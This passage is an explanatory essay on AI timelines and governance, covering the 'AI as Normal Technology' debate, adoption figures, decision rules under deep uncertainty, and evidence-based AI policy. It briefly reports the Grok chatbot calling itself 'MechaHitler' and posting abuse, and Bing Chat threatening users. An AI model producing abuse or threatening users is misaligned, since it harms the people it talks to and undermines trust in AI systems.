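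Forecasters can say in advance what would change their minds, so that they can't explain away the evidence later. In a post on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt promised to shorten his timelines radically if Claude Mythos made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Anthropic's staff later reported about a sixfold gain with Claude Mythos 5, but METR considered such polls very weak evidence. The condition is clear, but nobody has measured productivity well enough to say whether it was met. Sarma and colleagues suggest events that may be easier to observe. For example, they would reconsider any forecast that puts AGI far in the future if AI completed software projects of several weeks by itself.

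The AI Futures Project aims to update its forecasts every quarter, so it can respond quickly to new evidence and readers can see how its views have changed. It also revises its method. Until August 2026, its model relied on METR's time horizon to predict when an automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

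The new method subtracts 1 from the speed-up and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. AI that makes no difference has a speed-up of 1, and so a remainder of zero. A speed-up of 1.5 leaves 0.5, which doubles to 1 and then to 2, so the speed-up goes from 1.5 to 2 and then to 3. This avoids having to choose a time horizon, but it depends on knowing how much AI really speeds up programmers. Continuing to score the old method alongside the new one could test whether the change was an improvement.

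## Is AI different enough from earlier technologies to need different reasoning?

Even with a perfect forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030, we wouldn't know how many people will be doing different work by then. Employers have to put a technology to use first, which took decades with electricity and computers. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will move much faster. Two weeks after the scenario came out in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known argument that AI won't.

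### Why a better model isn't enough

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because someone has to turn each new method into a product, people have to adopt it, and firms, laws and habits then have to adjust. Normal technologies can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet among them. Narayanan's slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and the later adjustment might be software tailored to each person. A breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first of these stages.

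Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little at first. Productivity did not clearly rise until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came from redesigning whole factories around production lines. Managers had to work out the new layouts by trial and error and change how they hired and trained people.

The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) gives another reason steam was slow. It cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. If an industry produces 2% of a country's output and doubles its productivity, national output rises by only about 2%. Information technology raised productivity much faster than steam, so the delay varies a great deal between technologies.

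Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to spot. A tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

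Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but driving mistakes can injure people, so car developers could only expand their road tests gradually.

Organisations also rely on tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. An AI system can't learn this from text, so developers may have to adapt the system separately for each industry or even each firm. Privacy rules also limit how much firms can share.

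This argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. If they are right, earlier general-purpose technologies remain a useful reference class for AI's economic effects, even though test scores go out of date within months.

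### What might make AI different

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, spend millions of dollars and train its staff. A doctor can ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan without anyone's approval, and the same model can help a lawyer or a programmer. Developers need huge data centres, but their customers already have the computers and phones they need. A developer can give millions of people access to a new model the day it is ready.

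Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can now get access to AI almost instantly, but expect this to make adoption only slightly faster. People came to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper, and had time to learn how to use it. People who get access to AI still need time to learn how to use it.

Whether bold users set the pace seems to depend on who can stop them. The self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Chatbot companies have had an easier time. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

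The AI Futures Project also denies there is a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn from the world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only ten or twenty hours of practice, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars may show only how much data current AI needs. This is a good reply about learning, but a regulator also needs proof of safety. By the rule of three, showing that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the car learned to drive.

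The most important disagreement is about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research and then progress so quickly that past technologies become a poor guide. METR's finding that AI has probably already sped up development at Anthropic makes this harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

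Slow institutions may be a danger as well as a brake on change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares technological progress at ten times the normal speed to a century in which everyone was awake for only 100 minutes a day. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings 15 days in advance. The same delay would matter much more if ten times as much happened in the meantime.

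A critic can also accept that AI's effects will be gradual and still reject the comparison with past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by the blogger oliviahelens, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But AI could still be a different kind of technology from electricity, even if its effects arrive just as slowly.

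### Where the two sides agree

Later in 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, including learning new tasks and working on its own. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

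Much of the dispute is therefore about whether developers can build such a system soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast developers could build it. *AI 2027* argues that AI could reach that point mainly by automating AI research, which faces few outside obstacles.

Some of the common ground may already be gone. Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group only barely agreed, with median forecasts between 2030 and 2035. By November 2026, those still working on the forecasts expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is a different milestone, but they thought it would bring strong AGI much closer.

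The two groups had also agreed that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole process, but not dramatically. It is debatable whether the doubled pace METR estimated at Anthropic counts as dramatic.

### What the adoption figures measure

Both sides use adoption figures as evidence, but the figures measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI (Census Bureau's broader question) | About 18% in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 | How much each firm uses it |
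| US adults who use generative AI | 40% in August 2024 | How often they use it |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5% to 3.5% in August 2024 | How much it helps |
| Revenue of a leading AI company, at an annual rate | About $20 billion in 2025, $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | What customers gain from it |

The revenue figures come from the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* and from Zvi's report on Anthropic, so they may describe two different companies. Even so, revenue more than tripled while the share of US firms using AI rose by only about a fifth. Both can be right because revenue also rises when existing customers use AI more heavily, and it includes consumers and foreign firms. For the adoption share, the Census Bureau counts each firm once, whether it has five employees or 50,000.

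We can estimate AI's effect on the economy by multiplying the share of work hours in which people use it by the extra output in each of those hours. The study behind the 2024 figures put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, a quarter of the share of hours, which amounts to assuming that people produce 25% more while they use AI. If they used it for 2% of their hours, the total gain would be 0.5%. A model that helped twice as much would raise this to only 1%, whereas using the original model for 20% of hours would raise it to 5%.

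A single figure can support different forecasts. If the share of US firms using AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. If it keeps growing by the same proportion every eight months, it will get there in spring 2029. If it follows an S-curve, the usual shape for adoption, it will get there in late 2029. The share has risen four points over eight months, which is too small a change to show which forecast is right.

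Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer by number of users. It reached 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while computers reached 20% in three years. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and its owners may have used it for more hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

Figures on doctors' use of AI show how much the wording matters. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. "Clinical decisions" may include looking up a dose, and the two surveys may have sampled different kinds of doctors. Neither figure shows how often doctors followed the advice.

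Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, less than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. With several hundred million users, that could still be millions of people. The low share was also partly due to the product's design, because use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the reasoning mode automatically. Changing the design removed that obstacle much faster than anyone could have rebuilt a factory.

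### Harms that don't wait for adoption

Slow adoption gives people time to adjust to an effect of AI only if that effect depends on wide adoption. AI can't cause mass unemployment until many employers use it to replace staff. But a criminal can use AI to break into a company's computers without redesigning a workplace or satisfying a regulator.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make this distinction themselves in *AI as Normal Technology*, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had asked whether AI is normal, and agreed with them about jobs but not about risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society prepares, and that it never depended on slow adoption.

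| Harm | Who has to adopt AI first | How much slow adoption helps |
|---|---|---|
| Large job losses | Many employers | A lot |
| Cyber attack | One capable attacker | Little, and it may leave defenders behind |
| Bad official decision based on a chatbot's advice | A few officials | Little |
| Accident with an unreleased model | The developer | Hardly at all |

Slow adoption can make cyber attacks worse. An attacker may start using a new model within days, while hospitals and water companies take years to install the defences that the same model makes possible. Some of the delays that protect jobs would also leave more targets exposed.

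The AI Futures Project thinks the most important users will be AI developers, governments and the military. Developers can use their own models before anyone else and need no permission to change how they work. The project also mentions suspicions that officials used a chatbot to calculate US tariffs in April 2025, because several leading models suggested a similar formula. The government denies this. If the suspicions are correct, a few minutes of use affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the share of work hours spent using AI.

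### Which past technology is the right comparison?

Suppose an office manager wants to know how soon AI will change office employment. We can estimate this by counting forward from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, using the time earlier technologies took to have a large effect. The times in this table are rough.

| Reference class | Time to a large effect | Date for AI | Main similarity | Main difference |
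|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | About 40 years | Early 2060s | Firms had to reorganise work | Factories needed new buildings and machines |
| Office computers and software | About 15 years | Late 2030s | They automated clerical tasks | Someone had to program each task |
| The internet | 10 to 15 years | 2032 to 2037 | It used equipment that many people came to own | Much of its value depended on others joining |

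In the table, electricity and office computers raised productivity, while the internet reduced work for particular occupations, such as travel agents. Productivity can rise without employment falling if people buy more of what has become cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into tasks that AI can't yet do, including specifying and checking its work. An office might therefore change what its staff do long before it employs fewer of them.

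The dates also depend on when we start counting. ChatGPT couldn't carry out a long task by itself in 2022. If we start from when agents became useful for office work, perhaps in 2025 or 2026, every date moves three or four years later.

To choose between these comparisons, we need to know what caused each delay and whether the same cause applies to AI. Suppose electricity's 40-year delay consisted of 20 years waiting for old factories to wear out and 20 years learning to organise the new ones. Offices that use AI can skip most of the waiting, which would move the date from the early 2060s to the early 2040s. If the waiting took 30 of the 40 years, the date would be in the early 2030s. We can't work out the split from the 40-year total alone.

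The AI Futures Project's argument suggests new employees as another reference class. If a manager can give work to an AI system the way a lawyer gives it to a paralegal, the relevant delay is the time it takes to train a recruit, usually months. Today's systems don't fit this comparison well, because they still make errors that few paralegals would make. The comparison would fit strong AGI almost by definition, so people who expect strong AGI in five years will reasonably choose different comparisons from those who expect it in fifty.

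The AI Futures Project compares this choice to the early days of COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described "growthers", who extended the curve of infections, and "base-raters", who doubted the worst forecasts because the world rarely changes that fast. The growthers were right about COVID-19, but base rates are often more reliable than expert opinion, as Cowen noted at the time. The growthers could also point to a simple mechanism, in which each infected person infected several others. AI has no equally well-measured mechanism linking better models to changes in office work.

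The three historical comparisons are therefore most useful for estimating a range of dates. If AI remains a tool that firms have to fit into their work, a sweeping change in office employment looks unlikely by 2028 but quite plausible by 2040.

### What evidence would favour each side?

Many facts that people cite in this argument fit both views. Thompson pointed out in May that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but it also fits *AI 2027*, because both sides agreed that AI would have ordinary economic effects until it came close to strong AGI. Both also expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

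A general-purpose assistant that worked without special preparation would count against the normal-technology view. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if one appeared in 2025 or 2026. Large gains at firms that had not reorganised would also count against his view, as would an AI system that learned an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience inside a company. Continued acceleration in AI research would be further evidence against it, especially if the acceleration spread to fields that depend on slow physical experiments.

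Narayanan and Kapoor have also made definite predictions about AI's abilities. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For the persuasion prediction, they wouldn't count an experiment in which people give up a small bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly.

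Their prediction that change will take decades is harder to test in the near term. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025 and decline to describe 2035, because they think human choices could lead to very different futures. The AI Futures Project complains that this leaves no timetable to check. It gives dates in its own forecasts but has changed them several times.

A more useful test would be to track what happens after AI becomes able to do a particular kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system for such moments. Suppose it showed that agents could handle insurance claims as reliably as experienced staff. If most insurers were still processing claims the old way ten years later, that would be strong evidence that organisations set the pace of adoption. But electricity would look like the wrong comparison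 for that kind of work if most insurers had switched within a year without redesigning their offices.

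## How can one decide when the probabilities are unreliable?

It may take ten years to find out how quickly insurers or hospitals adopt AI, but governments have to decide sooner whether to restrict it, test it or leave it alone. Normally they would weigh each possible outcome by its probability. For AI, expert estimates of some of these probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody has a long enough record of forecasts to show who is right. There are several ways to decide without reliable probabilities, but each depends on other judgements.

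### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early days of motoring, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time the larger problems were obvious, people had built their towns and working lives around cars.

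The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe in the second International AI Safety Report is similar, but it applies to rules as well as technology. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. A bad rule can be as hard to remove as a bad technology, because companies hire staff and design products to comply with it.

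Rapid change makes waiting for evidence less useful, because studies of AI often come out after the developer has replaced the model they tested. Meanwhile the technology keeps spreading. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026.

AI is easier to change than cars were in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it for everyone within a day. But the developer can't recall weights it has published, and the habits, jobs and data centres that grow up around AI are much harder to change.

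Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, proposes "experimental governance" rather than slowing technology down or speeding lawmaking up. Regulators, developers and other affected groups would start working together early and keep testing and revising their decisions. This would give regulators information that only developers have at first. But regulators who rely on developers for information may find it harder to oppose them.

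### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A casino faces risk at the roulette table, because it knows the odds but not where the ball will land. Someone who starts a company to sell an entirely new product faces uncertainty, because there are no comparable cases from which to calculate the odds. AI involves both. Testers can measure how often a model fails at a fixed set of tasks, but nobody can calculate the odds that AI will soon take over most AI research.

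*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes a harder situation called deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, how causes lead to effects, or how good or bad the outcomes would be.

People disagree about AI in all these ways. They dispute the odds of rapid progress, whether better models or slow-moving organisations set the pace of change, and how much medical research would have to speed up to justify a small chance of catastrophe. More data may not settle such arguments. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI's timing and risks.

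### Are estimates of extinction risk good enough for policy?

The dispute over probabilities is sharpest for existential risk from AI, which includes human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of this risk. They think nobody can justify these numbers to a sceptic, and a government that limits people's freedom has to be able to explain why.

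They argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because no past event is much like it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids without having seen one hit the Earth, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to how often larger ones occur. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, so they have to rely on their own judgement.

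Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of it happening by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

A good track record wouldn't show whose estimate to trust. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher, even under the more sensitive of two common scoring rules. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores much more equally, and by a rough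 calculation about 100,000 would be enough, but the tournament had only 172 questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that policymakers can misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%.

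The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He points out that "unlikely" also expresses a probability, only less clearly, and that a space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance of a Mars landing than for a 25% chance. In his view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. He therefore puts the probability of heads at 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction.

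Forecasters can sometimes give useful probabilities for events with no close precedent. On Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. News changed that estimate from week to week, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think little evidence could move an estimate of extinction risk either way. They largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to using estimates of extinction risk in policy.

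A decision still depends on a probability even when nobody states one. A government that ignores a danger acts as if the danger were too unlikely to be worth dealing with. Narayanan and Kapoor favor addressing AI risk with policies that make sense for a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

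*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes choosing without probabilities. People suggest many courses of action, criticise each one, and choose whichever best survives the criticism, spending more effort on more important decisions. If several survive, they continue until one is left. This is a good way to eliminate bad plans, but a minister with two plausible plans and a deadline still has to weigh one against the other.

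### One table, three answers

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Suppose a government can wait, introduce measures in stages and tighten them as AI improves, or impose strict measures immediately. The losses below are invented and include both harm from AI and benefits lost through regulation.

| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
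|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Staged measures | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Strict measures | 40 | 30 | 30 |

To find the expected cost, we multiply each cost by its probability and add the results. Suppose the probabilities are 80% for slower progress, 15% for continued progress and 5% for acceleration. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 11. Staged measures have an expected cost of 13.5 and strict measures 38, so the government should wait.

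A small change in the probabilities reverses this ranking. If the chance of acceleration is 10% and the chance of a slowdown is 75%, the expected loss is 16 for waiting and 15.5 for staged measures. Nobody can forecast AI well enough to tell a 5% chance of acceleration from a 10% chance.

Readers can also use the table to work out what probability a decision implies. If the chance of continued progress stays at 15%, waiting is cheapest only when the chance of acceleration is below about 9%, so a government that accepts these costs and waits is acting as if the chance is that low. Staged measures are cheapest between about 9% and 54%, so people who put the chance of acceleration at 15% and at 50% can support the same policy.

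A government that doesn't trust any of the probabilities can use minimax regret. The regret of an option is its cost minus the cost of the best option in the same future. For example, if progress accelerates, waiting costs 100 and strict measures cost 30, so waiting has a regret of 70.

| | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Staged measures | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
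| Strict measures | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staged measures. A more pessimistic rule is to choose the option whose highest possible cost is lowest. That option is strict measures, which cost at most 40, while staged measures could cost 50 and waiting 100, so three defensible rules lead to different choices.

Now suppose rapid progress would overtake the staged measures, so they would cost 100 under acceleration instead of 50. Their largest regret rises to 70, and strict measures become the minimax regret choice. The choice switches once staged measures cost more than 70 under acceleration. People who use this rule need to agree on how well staged measures would work under acceleration, even if they disagree on how likely acceleration is.

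That question may be easier to investigate. A government can run an exercise to see how long its agencies take to respond to a dangerous new model. Other consequences are as hard to estimate as the probabilities. For example, nobody can count the inventions that a strict rule would prevent.

Minimax regret also gives a far-fetched future the same weight as a likely one, and its result can change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a complete ban were added to the original table, with costs of 80, 60 and 5. Its largest regret is 80, so it is not chosen. But the ban lowers the best possible cost under acceleration from 30 to 5, which raises the largest regret of staged measures to 45. The largest regret of strict measures is still 40, so they now win, although neither policy has changed. A campaigner could therefore change the result by getting an extreme proposal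 onto the list.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, is a method for finding a plan that does reasonably well in many futures, even if it is the best in none of them. Analysts start with a proposed plan and a computer model of its consequences. They run the model with hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for what the cases where the plan fails have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. Decision makers wait until the end to ask whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth preventing. Water agencies in southern California have used the method to plan for an uncertain climate.

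In the invented example, the staged measures failed because rapid progress overtook them. Suppose better monitoring added 3 to their cost in every future but, with that included, cut their cost under acceleration from 100 to 48. They would then cost 13, 23 and 48, and their largest regret would be 18, compared with 40 for strict measures. Robust decision making tries to improve the options in this way, rather than only choosing from a fixed list as minimax regret does.

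Water planners can use established models of rainfall and reservoirs, but no equally well-tested model exists of how regulation affects AI progress or how AI progress affects society. Thousands of computer runs could therefore make a plan look well tested when the results only reflect the modelers' assumptions.

Scenario planning requires less mathematics. Planners write a few contrasting accounts of the future and ask how each plan would turn out in them. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts this way, noting that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners should look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult, especially those for which nobody has prepared.

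Official work on AI already uses this approach. The OECD published scenarios up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), the OECD assigned no probabilities to the scenarios and thought the evidence was too weak to rule any of them out. Bengio and colleagues drew on the OECD's research for their report.

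Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI comes soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it comes later. They also think security measures should respond to the capabilities found in models before release, while help for workers can respond to actual job losses. But it takes years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance, so governments would have to start before the losses appear.

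People often argue for planning around the earliest plausible date for AGI because preparing too late could be disastrous, while preparing too early would only waste some money. Sarma and colleagues accept this argument for security, but warn that premature rules can do less visible harm by favouring large companies over start-ups, holding back open models and discouraging research. They say that, taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any precaution. They also admit that many of their proposals would come too late if AGI arrived within a few years.

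Whether a policy works in every scenario depends on whose goals it is judged by. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for the US government, and one of their goals is to keep the US lead in AI. Another government might not want that in any scenario.

Xavier proposes that public bodies use rules that would still work if progress slowed, continued or accelerated, and review them every three or six months. He hasn't tested the proposal. Even between quarterly reviews, the leading model on Epoch AI's index would typically change about twice.

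### Steps that can't be undone

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a natural area. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but if it floods the valley now, it can't undo the decision. Keeping the choice open is therefore valuable when better information is on the way, and economists call this value option value. To justify building the dam now, its benefits have to exceed its costs by at least the option value.

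Publishing a model's weights is similarly hard to undo. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, and publishing it would bring a benefit of 50 if it is safe and a harm of 100 if it is dangerous. The expected benefit of publishing now is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. Suppose also that a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, but the delay would cut the benefit of a safe model to 40. The developer could then publish only if the model was safe, for an expected benefit of 0.8 × 40 = 32. Waiting is better by 12, even though publishing now also has a positive expected benefit.

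This assumes that the test results are still relevant a year later. If the developer then wants to publish a newer model with the same odds of being safe, the results may not apply to it. Publishing after a year without useful results has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12. Waiting is better than publishing now only if the chance that the results still apply is more than 40%, because at 40% the expected benefit of waiting is 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 12 = 20, the same as publishing now.

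Calculating option value also requires probabilities, so it doesn't solve the problem of unreliable ones. Someone who distrusts the numbers can still treat option value as a reason to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. For example, a developer could offer a model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If regulators hold back a useful medical system for two years, approving it later doesn't help patients who have died in the meantime. A company or country that falls behind may not catch up. People who fear a catastrophe tend to apply Arrow and Fisher's argument to releasing AI, and people who fear lost progress tend to apply it to regulating AI. Both can be right, and a government would have to compare what it might permanently lose by releasing AI with what it might permanently lose by regulating it.

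### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting has option value only if useful information arrives, and AI companies hold much of the information that governments need. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill intended to prevent AI catastrophes, and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. Some of the state's members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of such dangers. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that new rules should wait until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

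The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, took the milder position that AI risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Bommasani and some of the others later worked with Newsom on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that governments may never get the evidence if they demand too much of it before acting. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. They can easily find openly offensive statements about a group of people, but subtler biases often remain after developers train a model not to make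 such statements.

A lack of past disasters can also mislead. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%, by the formula behind the rule of three.

They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation by stressing scientific doubt. They object that the article didn't list the ties that five of Bommasani's co-authors had to companies that AI rules might affect. Its authors later added a note that some of them had other affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong.

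Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

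They list 15 aims for governments, including registers of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had met nine of the aims fully and five partly, while the UK and the US had each met only one, by setting up a government institute to study AI.

Mistakes in process rules usually do little harm. Suppose a law requires developers to register any model that cost more than a certain amount to train. Training cost is a poor guide to danger, so some harmless models will be registered, but their developers will only have to do some extra paperwork. If the law banned all models above that cost, the same mistake would deprive people of useful products.

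Companies may also have a reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a product's dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They want to make documentation compulsory and let courts compare a developer's records with its competitors', so that keeping poor records would make a company look worse. Companies might still word their reports with a future trial in mind, which is one reason to have independent assessments too.

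Bommasani and his co-authors have since made more specific proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to publish more about their safety practices, and track harm after release. They would also give legal protection to outside researchers who test models in good faith, because many companies' terms of service forbid the methods those researchers need. On these points they are now close to Casper and colleagues, but they still put more weight on marginal risk and would start with measures that are useful even without AI, such as making software more secure.

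Critics who fear premature rules have two main objections to process rules, and the first is that they burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. That is less reassuring for small companies that have made no such promises, unless the rules apply only to the largest developers.

The other objection is that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues agree that this could happen, but say it would be because the reports had persuaded lawmakers to act. Their answer is convincing if lawmakers weigh the reports fairly. A critic who expects lawmakers to seize on every alarming incident will still worry, since reporting duties are meant to uncover more incidents.

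## Can rules be written for abilities that do not exist yet?

A law can require developers to register their models and report incidents even if no one knows what the next model will be able to do. A rule against a particular danger is harder to write before the danger appears, because lawmakers may wrongly describe the ability that causes it or set the limit too high or too low.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes that Congress can take several years to act, which is why safety advocates have mostly asked for measures that keep options open. Lawmakers and companies have tried to work around the delay by limiting something they can measure beforehand, promising to act if an ability appears, and writing rules for how a product or a law may change.

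### Limits on training compute

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

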